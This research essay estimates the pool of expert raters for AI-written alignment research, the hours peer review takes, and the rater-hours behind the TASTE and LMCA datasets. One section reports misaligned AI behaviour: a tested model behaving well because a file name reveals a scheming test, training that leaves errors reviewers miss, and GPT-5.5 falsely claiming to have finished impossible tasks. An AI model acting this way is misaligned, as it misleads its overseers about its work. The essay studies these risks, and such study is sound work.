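A bigger uncertainty is what graduates do next. MATS reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety. If that held for every programme, the field would gain at least 1,600 people in 2026. Yet the staff list grows by only about 130 FTEs a year at its fitted rate. Part of the discrepancy must come from how the compiler modelled growth, and part from graduates who go to universities or to companies that aren't on the list. But MATS's prestige may also help its alumni get hired, and many graduates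 of other programmes probably don't find full-time research jobs in the field, at least not quickly. This is why the table includes only 10% to 20% of them.

That has an upside for a developer looking for raters, since a graduate between jobs has more free hours than a team lead at Anthropic. Developers could also recruit applicants who don't get into fellowships. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied for summer 2026 and 804 reached the stage at which mentors review applications. Mentors invited 519 of them to a work test or an interview, but MATS made only 126 offers, so nearly 400 people interested a mentor and got no offer. Some of them could presumably learn to rate, although hardly any would meet the middle criterion yet.

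### Senior researchers

MATS mentors direct other people's research, so they are a reasonable first group to count under the strict criterion. The summer 2026 cohort had about 100.

MATS accepted everyone who offered to mentor in summer 2022, but only 27% for winter 2026. If the winter 2026 rate applied to a cohort with 100 mentors, about 370 people would have volunteered, though that isn't yet a count of qualified senior people.

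Some mentors on MATS's current mentor page don't work on alignment, including a protein chemist, several pandemic-preparedness researchers and the chief executive of a training organisation. The share who do may be falling, because the autumn 2026 cohort added tracks for biosecurity and field-building. I assume that 60% to 80% of the 100 meet the strict criterion.

MATS may have rejected some of the other 270 because they lacked experience, and others because it had no room or already had enough mentors in the same speciality. There is no public breakdown of the reasons. If 20% to 50% of the 270 qualify, that adds 54 to 135 people.

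Many senior researchers never apply to be mentors. A professor with eight doctoral students has little reason to, and some employers may discourage it. If including those who don't apply raises the total by 30% to 100%, the strict pool is 150 to 430 people.

A rough check that doesn't use MATS gives 220 to 330 people, which is inside the range from the mentor calculation. The middle estimate has about 550 alignment researchers at listed organisations. If there is one research lead for every five to eight of them, that makes 70 to 110 leads. Outside those organisations, if each supervising professor produced four to six of the 890 papers from 2025 and 2026, there are another 150 to 220 people. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but both calculations rest on guesses, and different ratios could easily have made them disagree.

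The strict pool will also grow more slowly than the middle one. A fellowship can give a capable programmer six months of alignment research experience in less than a year, but it usually takes several years to lead two projects and then supervise other people's.

### The loose criterion

The loose criterion also counts anyone who meets ICML's 2026 rule for reviewers, which mainly requires having been a primary author of two peer-reviewed papers. The tracker lists 55,794 papers from the three conferences since 2019. If each paper has one primary author, at most about 27,900 people could have met the rule through those papers alone.

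The real number is much lower, because many people lead only one paper and some lead five. If repeat lead authors wrote 50% to 70% of the papers and each led three or four, there are 7,000 to 13,000 of them. Some have left research, but this estimate excludes everyone who qualified through other conferences and journals, so it may well be too low.

If these people pass a trial review at the 39% rate found in Stelmakh and colleagues' experiment, 2,700 to 5,100 remain. Adding everyone who meets the middle criterion brings the loose pool to between 4,000 and 8,100. The pass rate is the weakest part of this estimate, because a specialist in computer vision may struggle to judge a safety case.

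### Who could actually do the work

A qualified person may still be unavailable. Some employers restrict outside work, some people don't want to help a particular company, and some are too busy. No one has surveyed alignment researchers on whether they would take on paid rating, so we assume 20% to 50% would. The share depends on who is asking. OpenAI can assign its own researchers to rate, but probably can't hire Anthropic's.

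The rater also has to know the subject. Interpretability accounts for 28% of safety papers and alignment training for 20%, and researchers can usually judge work somewhat outside their own speciality. For a large speciality like these, we assume that 15% to 30% of the available people are competent to rate work in it.

| Criterion | Qualified | Available (assumed 20–50%) | Available and competent in one large speciality (assumed 15–30%) |
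|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 150–430, central 250 | 30–215, central 80 | 5–65, central 17 |
| Middle | 1,300–3,100, central 2,000 | 260–1,550, central 630 | 40–465, central 130 |
| Loose, after a trial review | 4,000–8,100, central 5,700 | 800–4,050, central 1,800 | 120–1,200, central 380 |

Each central figure is the product of the ranges' geometric means. The geometric mean, which is the square root of the low end times the high end, suits guesses that are multiplied together. The extremes require every guess to be wrong in the same direction, so they are less likely than the wide ranges might suggest. The ranges aren't true error bars because nobody has measured most of the inputs.

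A developer who wants ratings across all of alignment can use the "available" column, since each artifact can go to someone who knows the topic. The last column applies when all the artifacts are of one kind, for example if the model in training writes only interpretability proposals.

The choice of criterion affects the estimated pool size more than any other assumption. The pool is about eight times as large under the middle criterion as under the strict one. The evidence on credentials gives little reason to think that the extra seniority makes ratings more accurate, so the middle row is the most sensible default for most artifacts.

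Small specialities have few qualified raters even under the middle criterion. If 2% of available people could judge a control protocol competently, the central estimate would be about 13 people under the middle criterion and one or two under the strict one. Getting three independent ratings of each control artifact would then take nearly a quarter of the people who meet the middle criterion, and too few people would meet the strict one to provide three ratings.

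## How long does it take to judge a piece of research?

The demand for rater-hours depends heavily on how long each rating takes. Peer review is the best-measured example of experts judging research, because several surveys have asked reviewers how much time they spend.

### Hours per peer review

*Scientific sinkhole* (LeBlanc, Barnes and colleagues, 2023) is based on usable answers from 308 reviewers in 33 countries. The median first review took four hours, and the middle half of answers ranged from three to six. Reviewing a revised manuscript took another two hours. These times include reading, taking notes, writing, proofreading and filling in the journal's forms. At the reviewers' own salaries, the median first review cost US$179 and the median re-review US$72.

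Other surveys mostly found longer times. *The political economy of academic publishing* (Puehringer, Rath and Griesebner, 2021) surveyed Austrian social scientists with PhDs, who reported spending 7.35 hours per review. *A billion-dollar donation* (Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe, 2021) cites three earlier surveys, which found an average of 8.5 hours in 2008, an average of 6 hours in 2009 and a median of 5 hours in 2016.

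Some of the spread comes from mixing averages with medians. A few reviewers who spend days on a paper raise the average but hardly affect the median. The average is the right figure for a budget, because multiplying it by the number of reviews gives the total hours. LeBlanc and colleagues used medians because their data were skewed upwards, so four hours is probably a bit low for planning.

Machine-learning reviewers seem to be quicker. ISMIR, a conference on music information retrieval, surveyed 46 experienced reviewers in 2021 and found an average of three hours, with answers from 30 minutes to eight hours. One of them spent 60 to 90 minutes reading and 30 to 60 minutes writing. Reviewers surveyed by ICML (2012) reported an average of 28 hours for the whole process, including authors' replies and discussion. Several mentioned having six to eight papers to review, which would make it about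 3.5 to 4.7 hours per paper. That may be slightly high for reviewing alone, since 13% of those surveyed had also served as area chairs.

Newcomers are advised to spend less time than any of these averages. In the blog post *Concluding Thoughts on Reviewing for NIPS 2016*, a reviewer recalls a faculty member recommending two hours per review. The reviewer spent "way more" than that, even on a paper that should have been an obvious rejection.

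Paper length and workload both explain part of the difference between fields. In a comment published with the ICML (2012) survey, a reviewer from operations research reported spending two to three hours on the first review of a conference paper and at least four on a journal paper. The conference papers were shorter, but the journals also sent one paper at a time and allowed weeks or months for it, while ICML had sent six at once. The Austrian figure may reflect long manuscripts, a lighter load or different habits.

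All these times are self-reported. Aczel and colleagues looked for an objective measure and found only the average length of a review in one large database, about 390 words. They think people tend to overestimate how much they work. People who answer a survey about peer review are probably also more conscientious than average. *The State of Peer Review in Empirical Software Engineering* (Bogner and Verdecchia, 2026) surveyed 120 reviewers and found that 103 rated their own reviews as high or very high in quality, but only 29 said the same of the reviews they received.

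The surveys of reviewing time also predate ChatGPT. Bogner and Verdecchia cite an estimate that language models wrote or substantially modified 6.5% to 16.9% of the review text at major machine-learning conferences. Reviewing may therefore take less time now, but partly because reviewers do less of the judging. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) reports that the number of reviews per ICLR paper has stayed near four since 2021, while reviews have become shorter and reviewers less confident since 2022.

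### The total cost of peer review

Aczel and colleagues estimated how much time the world's researchers spent reviewing journal articles in 2020, and what that time was worth in the United States, China and Britain. For the United States, the calculation runs like this:

| Step | Result | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Articles published | 4,701,988 | Dimensions, a database covering 87,000 journals |
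| Manuscripts rejected after review | 3,847,081 | Assumes that journals accept 55% of the manuscripts they send to reviewers |
| Reviews | 21.8 million | Assumes three per accepted manuscript and two per rejected one |
| Hours, worldwide | 130.8 million | Assumes six hours per review |
| Hourly wage of a US reviewer | $69.25 | Average of a postdoc's and a full professor's salary, divided by 1,767 working hours |
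| Value of US reviewing | $1.5 billion | Gives US researchers 16.7% of reviews, the same as their share of articles |

The same method gives $627 million for China and $391 million for Britain. The paper converts the worldwide hours into almost 15,000 years of 24-hour days. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about 65,000 people reviewing full time.

The weakest inputs are in the second and third steps. The number of reviews per manuscript comes from Publons, a company that tracks peer review, which relied on general knowledge of the industry and had no specific data. Aczel and colleagues checked the assumption that journals accept 55% of reviewed manuscripts by supposing that out of 100 submissions, journals reject 45 without review, reject 25 after review and accept 30. They call these values speculative. If journals accepted only 40% of reviewed manuscripts, the same formula would give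 28 million reviews and 169 million hours. The Chinese wage is also doubtful. Professors' salaries are only 12% above postdocs' in the data, which Aczel and colleagues suspect are wrong.

They nevertheless call their result an underestimate. Dimensions doesn't include every journal, and they counted only articles, not conference papers or books. They also left out much of the reviewing that editors do themselves, and counted a report signed by several people as one person's work. To estimate the cost, they assumed that reviewers are spread across countries in the same way as authors, but English-speaking countries, which pay higher wages than most, probably do more than their share of reviewing.

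That argument is convincing for the number of reviews, but less so for the hours. Aczel and colleagues assumed six hours for every review, including second-round reviews, which they admit are probably shorter. With LeBlanc's medians of four hours for a first review and two for a re-review, the same 21.8 million reviews take 78 million hours, so whether the total exceeds 100 million depends on which survey is right.

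LeBlanc and colleagues give three totals of their own, the lowest of which is $1.1 billion a year. It covers 2.5 million articles in Scopus, a smaller database, with two first reviews and one re-review each. Adding other kinds of documents and a third reviewer raises the total to $1.7 billion. The formula from Aczel and colleagues gives a total of $6 billion.

The highest total is 5.6 times the lowest. LeBlanc and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger database and the inclusion of rejected manuscripts. Those changes raise the number of reviews from 7.5 million to 21.8 million, a factor of 2.9. The remaining factor of 1.9 comes from the average cost per review, which rises from $143 to $277 because the formula uses six hours for every review.

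Reviewing for machine-learning conferences takes a lot of expert time. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026), in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, estimate that reviewing the 30,709 submissions to NeurIPS 2026 took 184,000 hours. They assumed two hours per review, so the true figure could easily be twice as high. According to *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026), ICLR 2026 had 76,139 reviews from 18,054 reviewers. At three hours per review, that is about 228,000 hours. The invented training job described earlier would use 6,000 rater-hours, about 3% of either total.

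### What a review hour buys

Three or four hours is enough time to read a paper carefully and write an opinion, but usually not to check much of the work. In ICML's 2012 survey, 35% of reviewers hadn't opened the supplementary material for any of their papers. One wrote that reviewers often don't comment on the mathematics because they lack the time to verify it. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) notes that reviewers short of time often don't inspect code or compare a paper with the literature. Among the software-engineering reviewers, 110 of 120 named high workload as an obstacle to better reviews, and 82 said other people's reviews were often shallow.

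Such reviews are noisy. NeurIPS had two committees review the same sample of papers in 2014 and again in 2021, and both times the second committee rejected about half of what the first had accepted. Arbuzov and colleagues fitted a simple model to these results. A reviewer's score is the paper's quality plus random noise, where "quality" means whatever reviewers' judgments have in common. The noise has 2.45 times the variance of quality, so the average of n reviews correlates with quality by

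1 / √(1 + 2.45/n)

This gives 0.54 for one review, 0.74 for three and 0.87 for eight. Going from three reviews to eight takes ten more hours, at two hours per review. In the model, the chance that NeurIPS accepts a paper ranked between the top 3% and the top 10% then rises from 74% to 90%. The NeurIPS experiments varied the committee but not the time reviewers spent, so they don't show whether one reviewer who spent eight hours would do better than four who spent two hours each.

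A single reviewer also misses a lot. Kim and colleagues split the published reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and related journals into individual criticisms and found that a second human reviewer raised only about a quarter of the first one's points. *Peer reviewing in ML*, a set of notes, reports an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one reviewer in 80 was suspicious of an error in a paper. The notes give few details, so this is weak evidence about how often reviewers miss errors in general.

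Kim and colleagues had 45 scientists judge whether each of 2,960 criticisms of those 82 papers was correct, important and supported by sufficient evidence. This took 469 hours, or 9.5 minutes per criticism and 5.7 hours per paper, presumably including the time to read the paper. The papers averaged 8,820 words and about 36 criticisms each, and most came with supplementary files and code. The scientists' job was easier than a reviewer's in one respect, because somebody else had already found the possible problems.

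**Inspecting the code and results.** The best figures come from *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether AI agents can replicate machine-learning papers from scratch. Starace and colleagues worked with each paper's authors to write a rubric that splits the replication into pass-or-fail requirements, such as whether the code implements a certain algorithm or the output matches a particular result. They kept splitting until they thought an expert who knew the paper could check each item in under 15 minutes. The 20 rubrics average 416 items, which would take 104 hours at 15 minutes each. In the team's early tests, grading took "on the order of tens of hours per paper", so many items probably took much less than 15 minutes.

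Each rubric took an expert several full days to write, and several weeks to finish with review and revisions. A rater judging a new paper has no rubric, so they have to work out what to check, but they don't need to check all 416 items. Checking the 20 to 40 that matter most to the conclusion would take five to ten hours at 15 minutes each.

**Rerunning the experiments** can take very little human time if the author supplies working code. PaperBench requires every submission to include a script that regenerates the results on a clean machine. The agents' scripts ran for 5.5 minutes on average, but many were for poor or partial replications, and a real training experiment could run for days. Starace and colleagues also found that the original authors' published code was often incomplete or had bugs.

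Replicating a paper from scratch takes far longer than any review. Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had, or were studying for, a PhD in machine learning. On a subset of three papers, their best of three attempts at each paper averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work. They could use AI assistants, but those of early 2025 were much weaker than today's. *ReplicationBench* (2025) contains 111 tasks from 20 astrophysics papers, and the estimated expert time per task ranges from a few minutes to several weeks.

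AI systems can already do some of this checking. In 2025, a judge built on OpenAI's o3-mini graded a PaperBench submission for about $66. Its pass-or-fail verdicts scored 0.83 against human experts' verdicts, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and random verdicts score 0.49. In the study by Kim and colleagues, 60% of criticisms from a GPT-5.2 reviewing agent were correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48% of those from each paper's best human reviewer. Both models are now old, and current ones are presumably better.

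It is less clear how much rater time this saves, because someone still has to decide which of the AI's criticisms are right. An AI review in that study had about four criticisms, so checking them at 9.5 minutes each would take about 40 minutes. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial of AI reviews at the AI conference AAAI in its 2026 cycle, including a survey of participants. Reviewers said the AI raised points that a human would have struggled to catch and overlooked others that a human would probably have caught. Most said it didn't change their evaluation of the paper. AI reviews therefore look more useful for doing the code checks that raters would otherwise skip than for replacing the raters' reading.

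### Why AI-written alignment research may take longer

Most of these times are for research that people wrote, but raters in the training loop would judge an AI's work. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why an AI's errors may be harder to find. They don't estimate how many extra hours raters would need, and the five reasons would affect a budget in quite different ways.

Optimisation pressure can make research take longer to judge, because training on expert approval tends to leave the errors that reviewers miss. A rater who gives such work the usual four-hour reading is looking for errors that training has mostly removed, and a second four-hour reading wouldn't help much. The extra time has to go into checks that earlier raters didn't do, such as rerunning an experiment or testing it under different conditions. This problem should grow as training goes on, so a rating might need more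 hours late in a training run than at the start.

AI systems also make mistakes that people rarely make. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective) and saves it as "scheming_test.py". The model being tested could see the file name and behave well because of it, and a human reviewer probably wouldn't think to check the name. Checking for such mistakes should take less time with experience, because once raters know about a mistake they can add it to a checklist or have a program search for it.

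Another reason is that errors in AI-written research are likely to be correlated, because the agents share training data and often the same weights. Suppose ten papers each suggest that a new system isn't scheming, but all rely on the same doubtful assumption about how models behave. Rating each paper separately might never reveal that together they provide little more evidence than one. Somebody has to read them together, which takes time beyond the individual ratings. Correlation can also save time, since a rater who finds the shared mistake in one paper knows where to look in the other nine.

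The fourth reason is volume. More papers put raters under pressure to hurry, even though they don't make any one paper harder to judge. Raters could end up with loads like those in the software-engineering survey, whose respondents each write an estimated 25 to 32 reviews a year. Two-thirds of them call their load high or very high.

Finally, an AI might produce arguments that people can't follow, perhaps because they depend on unfamiliar concepts. More rater-hours wouldn't help. This concern applies mainly to systems much more capable than their raters, and is less relevant to a developer who wants ratings of experiment plans now.

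AI-written work may also be easier to check in some ways. A developer can require an agent to supply a script that reproduces every result, keep full logs and answer a rater's questions immediately, which few human authors do. Bowkis and colleagues suggest making agents point out their important decisions, although they doubt that better interfaces will be enough. But an agent's account of its own work isn't always reliable. They cite a test in which GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples.

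It seems reasonable to allow one to two times the usual hours for a full AI-written paper with code. Nobody appears to have measured this, so the multiplier is a guess. If raters only read the paper, doubling their time would probably achieve little.

### Hours by type of artifact

The table shows how many hours one rater needs to judge one artifact. The first two rows are placeholders, because projects that collected ratings of proposals and arguments provide better evidence. The row for checking a paper's code includes four hours of reading plus the time for the 20 to 40 checks described above.

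| Artifact and depth of checking | Hours | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Short argument or critique, read once | 0.1–0.5 | Assumed |
| Proposal of a page or two | 0.25–1 | Assumed |
| Experiment report, read without its code | 1–3 | Assumed |
| Full paper, read and reviewed | 3–6 | Measured by self-report |
| Revised version of a paper the rater has already reviewed | 1–2 | Measured by self-report |
| Full paper, with about 36 ready-made criticisms to check | 5.7 on average | Measured |
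| Full paper, plus 20–40 checks of its code and results | 9–14 | Assumed, using PaperBench's limit of 15 minutes per check |
| The same checks on an AI-written paper | 9–28 | Assumed, at one to two times the row above |
| Replication attempt, graded against a complete rubric | Tens of hours, plus several days to write the rubric | Measured roughly |
| Replication from scratch | More than 48 | Measured as a minimum, since the best attempts were still incomplete at 48 hours |

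## What did existing collections of expert ratings take?

Two projects have had experts rate short pieces of hard-to-check research, and both describe their methods in enough detail to estimate the rater-hours. Baig and colleagues had researchers rate AI-written proposals for TASTE, their benchmark of how well models predict safety researchers' preferences. A group at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked with Anthropic to rate arguments about philosophy, decision theory and AI risk. Both groups mainly wanted to test models, which probably takes fewer ratings than training them.

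### TASTE: 135 proposals in about 90 hours

Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that full-time researchers had pitched to Anthropic's Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, inferred questions that could have motivated these proposals, then wrote 80 new proposals for each question. Model graders and a human-supervised AI agent cut each set of 80 to three, which left 45 questions and 135 proposals of roughly 280 words each.

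Ten researchers rated the proposals between March and June 2026. They were asked to imagine being a mentor choosing projects for two fellows, each with four months and a computing budget of $15,000 a month. They were also asked to overlook easily fixed details, such as the choice of dataset, and to mark two proposals as roughly equal unless they were confident that one was better. They could skip questions outside their expertise but seem to have rarely done so, since the dataset has 1,071 of the 1,080 possible overall scores from before and after discussion.

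Four researchers rated the proposals for each question. They took five questions at a time, spending 90 minutes alone and then 60 minutes discussing their disagreements in pairs. The total is therefore:

45 questions ÷ 5 = 9 groups

9 groups × 4 raters × 2.5 hours = 90 rater-hours

Five questions have 15 proposals in total, so each rater spent about six minutes working alone on each proposal and four minutes discussing it. The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals, so the ratings took about one rater-hour per pair.

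These protocol hours leave out reading the instructions, arranging the meetings, producing the proposals, and attempts that went badly. For example, Baig and colleagues had four of the ten researchers rate proposals for another 24 questions, but agreement was much lower and they kept those ratings out of the benchmark. If all four rated every question at the same pace, that took another 48 hours and raised the time per pair to 1.5 rater-hours.

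In a further collection, the researchers compared proposals of about 500 words without discussing them or recording their confidence. They agreed about half the time, the rate expected from guessing. Baig and colleagues concluded that the researchers needed more time and a discussion stage. Anyone collecting ratings of a new kind of artifact should probably budget for at least one failure like this.

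### What the discussions achieved

Agreement with researchers outside the pair rose from 53% to 68%, but this rise combines the effects of the discussions and the filter for strong confidence. Discussion alone brought no visible improvement, since agreement across all confidence levels was 53% before the discussions and 49% after them.

| Rater's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
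|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Before the discussions, researchers' confidence hardly predicted agreement. Afterwards it did, and the gap between strong and medium confidence is too large to attribute to chance. One explanation is that the discussions mostly taught researchers which of their opinions others would share. That would still be useful, because a developer could then discard the opinions that others were unlikely to share.

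The rise from 59% to 68% is weaker evidence, since the later figure comes from only 58 pairs. Baig and colleagues point out that agreement rose for all seven researchers who still had strong-confidence preferences after discussion. But one of them, R1, supplied 30 of the 58 pairs, and R1's agreement rose only from 59% to 62%. The other six supplied two to eight pairs each. The discussions took 36 of the 90 hours, so it would be worth testing them on a larger sample before paying for them at scale.

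### How much the filtering discarded

The four raters each saw three proposals for each of the 45 questions, which allowed three comparisons per rater per question, or 540 in total. After discussion, they scored one proposal higher than the other in 353 of these. They had strong confidence in 65, and the scores differed by at least two points in 19. A limit on how often a proposal could appear removed one more, leaving 18.

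The benchmark's other 74 pairs combine proposals written for different questions. Nobody compared these side by side, so Baig and colleagues inferred each preference from the scores one rater gave both proposals. This produced many more pairs from the same 90 hours. The next table covers both kinds of pair together.

| Pairs kept | Number | Rater-minutes per pair | Agreement with other researchers |
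|---|---|---|---|
| Strong confidence, scores at least one point apart | 979 | 5.5 | 64–68% |
| Strong confidence, scores at least two points apart | 166 | 33 | 79–83% |
| Same, with no proposal in more than ten pairs | 92 | 59 | 77% |

The cost of a label therefore varies more than tenfold with the standard it has to meet. The 979 pairs contain much less information than 979 independent pairs would, because many of them reuse the same few scores. One proposal appeared 40 times in the set of 166, so Baig and colleagues imposed the limit.

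Part of the reason so few pairs survived is that the scores were bunched together. Of the 1,071 overall scores, 72% were a 2 or a 3 out of 5, and only 20 were a 5. A collection that mixed excellent proposals with poor ones would produce more clear preferences per hour. But a developer can't always arrange that mix, since a model in training tends to produce proposals of similar quality and the developer needs to know which are slightly better.

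The 77% is uncertain. It is based on 85 of the 92 pairs, because the other seven showed no clear preference, and removing different pairs would have given between 70% and 82%. Without the four most frequent proposals, it falls to about 70%, on 52 pairs. Baig and colleagues also give a stricter calculation that counts only pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, which gives 83% but covers only 50 of the 92. They tested their filters on the same data that produced the 77%, so a new set of proposals might well give a lower figure.

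Fable 5's leading score of 60% is uncertain by about ten points. Halving that margin would take about four times as many pairs, or 360 rater-hours if each pair took as long to rate as before. Some of the model's errors look fixable. When it could see the question, it matched the researchers on 69% of pairs from different questions but only 31% of pairs from the same question. The models tended to favor proposals that answered the question well, despite instructions to ignore this. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, Fable 5's score on same-question pairs rose to 47%.

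### Would more time have helped?

A reader of the post in which Baig and colleagues announced TASTE also worked out that raters spent about ten minutes per proposal, and objected that this is too little for a considered opinion. The recorded discussions give some idea of what extra time could fix. A model sorted 129 disagreements by their main cause:

| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
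| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One rater misread the proposal | 17% |
| One rater didn't know about earlier work | 9% |
| Both raters found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal had to answer the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Slower reading might prevent the misreadings, a literature search the gaps in knowledge, and clearer writing the confusion. Together these three causes make up 32%. More hours would probably help much less with the top two causes, which make up 44%. For example, two researchers who disagree about how a technique will generalise may have to wait for the experiment.

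Baig and colleagues recommend giving raters proposals from their own narrow area to reduce disagreements caused by different expectations about facts. This would be hard to do at scale. The human-written proposals behind TASTE came from control, model organisms and scalable oversight, and the central estimate for control was only about 13 available people under the middle criterion.

### LMCA: 2,140 ratings of arguments

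The Redwood dataset is called LMCA, for Language Model Conceptual Argumentation. Each entry is a position text, such as an argument for approval voting, with one or more critiques of it. Raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions, including how central the point it attacks is to the position, how strongly it refutes that point, and how good it is overall.

For example, one position text presents this argument as deriving a moral conclusion from factual premises alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This objection fails because the premise only reports what she believes. Three raters gave it overall scores of 0 to 0.05, and they gave 0.95 to 1 to the critique that the second premise hides a moral claim. Claude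 Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, gave the failed objection 0.9.

The dataset's versions are easy to confuse. The group first shared a version it considered half-baked, in the post *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*. The September 2025 paper by Cooper and colleagues describes 951 critiques with 1,458 ratings. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger release with 1,461 critiques of 560 position texts and 2,140 ratings. The only published timings come from the 2025 paper, so a cost estimate for the larger release has to assume that raters worked at the same pace.

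Rating a short position and critique took 5 to 15 minutes on average, so 2,140 ratings would take 178 to 535 hours. Four to six people also rated a validation set of about 50 critiques and spent 7 to 8 hours each in meetings about them, which adds 28 to 48 person-hours. The total is roughly 210 to 580 rater-hours, or 8 to 24 minutes per critique.

The true total is probably higher. Long texts take more than 15 minutes, and the raters also discussed and revised other scores. The group also wrote some of the position texts and picked the model-written critiques by hand, often choosing ones its best model judges disagreed on. That work takes time too, and the people who can do it well are largely the people who can rate.

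Scores also take less effort than explanations. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* notes that LMCA has few written comments, and that writing out a good chain of reasoning takes an expert much more effort than judging a critique. A developer who wants detailed written feedback should expect it to take longer than these times.

### What careful agreement costs

The validation set is the best evidence on what it takes to reach agreement. The 2025 version had 52 critiques. Four people rated all of them, one rated 43 and one rated 23, for a total of 274 ratings. Including meetings, that comes to between 51 and 117 rater-hours, or 1 to 2.2 hours per critique, which is at least five times the average for the whole dataset.

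Before the meetings, individual raters' scores differed from the final average by 0.08 to 0.13, and afterwards by 0.06 to 0.07. In most large disagreements, the raters ended within 0.3 of each other. Only three stayed large, including one about a critique of ethnic housing quotas that received overall scores from 0.13 to 0.70.

Having one rater recheck her own scores may achieve much of the improvement. Emery Cooper, the main rater, rechecked most of her scores on this set before seeing anyone else's, which reduced their distance from the eventual average from 0.123 to 0.077. She could consult the best AI judges' ratings, but the group thought this mattered much less than taking a second look. The comparison is somewhat circular because her revised scores went into the average. Still, a second look by one person takes a small fraction of the time that an eight-hour meeting takes from six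 people, so a developer should try it first.

The common causes of disagreement in LMCA were different from those in TASTE. LMCA raters most often read a text differently or disagreed about how much detail a critique needs to refute a position, and talking can settle many such differences. Judging a proposal, as in TASTE, also involves forecasting what an experiment would find and how much it would matter, and two people can understand each other perfectly and still forecast differently. The LMCA raters were also collaborators with a shared rubric, and their final agreement was measured just after they had argued with each other. TASTE's figures are a harder test because they compare people who hadn't talked.

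LMCA's ratings seem fairly reliable overall. According to Epoch AI, a model's LMCA score is 100 times the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average. Cooper and colleagues estimate that even a perfect judge would score only about 85, because the experts' ratings are noisy. In Arbuzov and colleagues' model of conference reviewing, a paper would need six or seven reviews to reach a correlation of 0.85 with its quality. LMCA reaches a similar estimated correlation with an average of about 1.5 ratings per critique, partly because its critiques range from hopeless to decisive and so are easier to tell apart.

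LMCA makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which combines three benchmarks. The other two need far fewer expert judgments per test item:

- ACCoRD checks whether a model's opinions are consistent, for instance whether it ever considers "A and B" more likely than "A" alone. Models generated almost 14,000 of these checks, and the group approved 567 by hand for use in the index.
- DTBench has 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory with known answers. Caspar Oesterheld wrote most of them and Cooper checked them all.

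In August 2026, the best model on the index was Anthropic's Opus 5, which scored 73.6 against an estimated ceiling of 91. Cooper and colleagues loosely expect models to start reaching LMCA's ceiling about a year later. The existing ratings would then no longer distinguish the best models from one another, and the group would need harder critiques or more raters per critique.

### Cost per usable rating

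| | TASTE | LMCA, August 2026 release |
|---|---|---|
| Artifacts rated | 135 proposals | 1,461 critiques |
| Ratings, counting a revised rating once | About 540 | 2,140 |
| Estimated rater-hours | 90 | 210–580 |
| Minutes per rating, including discussion | 10 | 6–16 |
| Labels in the benchmark | 92 pairs | 1,461 scored critiques |
| Rater-minutes per label | 59 | 8–24 |

The two projects spent similar amounts of time on each rating. TASTE's labels took several times as much rater time each because Baig and colleagues discarded most of the comparisons, while the LMCA group kept every critique. TASTE's labels are preferences between two proposals, whereas LMCA's are scores. The 2025 version of LMCA does contain 856 pairs of critiques that attack the same position, which took 10 to 29 rater-minutes per pair. But nobody filtered those pairs for confidence or for a large difference in score,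 so they should include many near-ties.

These times broadly support the placeholders in the earlier table of hours. The table gives 0.1 to 0.5 hours for a short argument, and the LMCA raters took 0.08 to 0.25 hours before any discussion. For a proposal of a page or two, the table gives 0.25 to 1 hour. TASTE's proposals were only about half a page, but the human-written ones they were modelled on averaged around 700 words, which would take 25 minutes (about 0.4 hours) to rate at TASTE's pace per word. The upper half of the range is safer for planning because the TASTE raters agreed so little.

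### Whose judgment do the ratings capture?

Cooper rated all but 16 of LMCA's 1,461 critiques. Her scores make up about two-thirds of all the ratings, so a model trained on LMCA mostly learns to predict her scores. At 5 to 15 minutes per critique, the rating took her 120 to 360 hours, or three to nine weeks of full-time work.

The other raters' scores are a check on Cooper's. In the 2025 version, Oesterheld's scores differed from Cooper's first scores by 0.139 on average over the 209 critiques both had rated. GPT-5, the best model at the time, differed by 0.208 on the same critiques. Cooper's judgments are therefore not idiosyncratic within this group. But the group is small, and its members discussed the rubric and each other's scores throughout the project. We can't infer from their agreement how far an interpretability researcher, or somebody sceptical of the whole approach, would agree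 with them.

TASTE has ten raters, but after filtering, three of them determine the preferred proposal in most of its pairs. R1's scores determine it in 38 of the 92 pairs, and two other raters' scores determine it in another 41. Four raters determine none. Before the limit on repeated proposals, R1's scores determined the preferred proposal in 110 of 166 pairs.

Filtering for strong confidence favours raters who often feel confident, whether or not they judge well. Among the 58 strong-confidence comparisons within a single question, other researchers agreed with R1 62% of the time and with the remaining six raters 75% of the time. The sample is too small to show that R1 was less reliable, but nothing in it justifies giving R1's opinion so much weight. A developer could cap each rater's share of the labels, but that would mean discarding more of them.

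Relying on few raters also lets a model learn their habits. When Baig and colleagues gave models examples of past ratings, the models often predicted preferences based on which techniques a particular researcher liked. One model wrote that a rater, R1, tended to give 3s and to mark down projects that relied heavily on synthetic data. Such shortcuts can help a model predict R1's ratings without making it better at recognising good research.

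For a first reward model, having one careful rater and several others who check a sample still looks like a better use of scarce hours than having ten people spend ten minutes on each artifact. A single rater applies one standard throughout, and checking a sample shows where other experts would object. The main risk is that this arrangement is hard to expand, because it depends on one person's patience.

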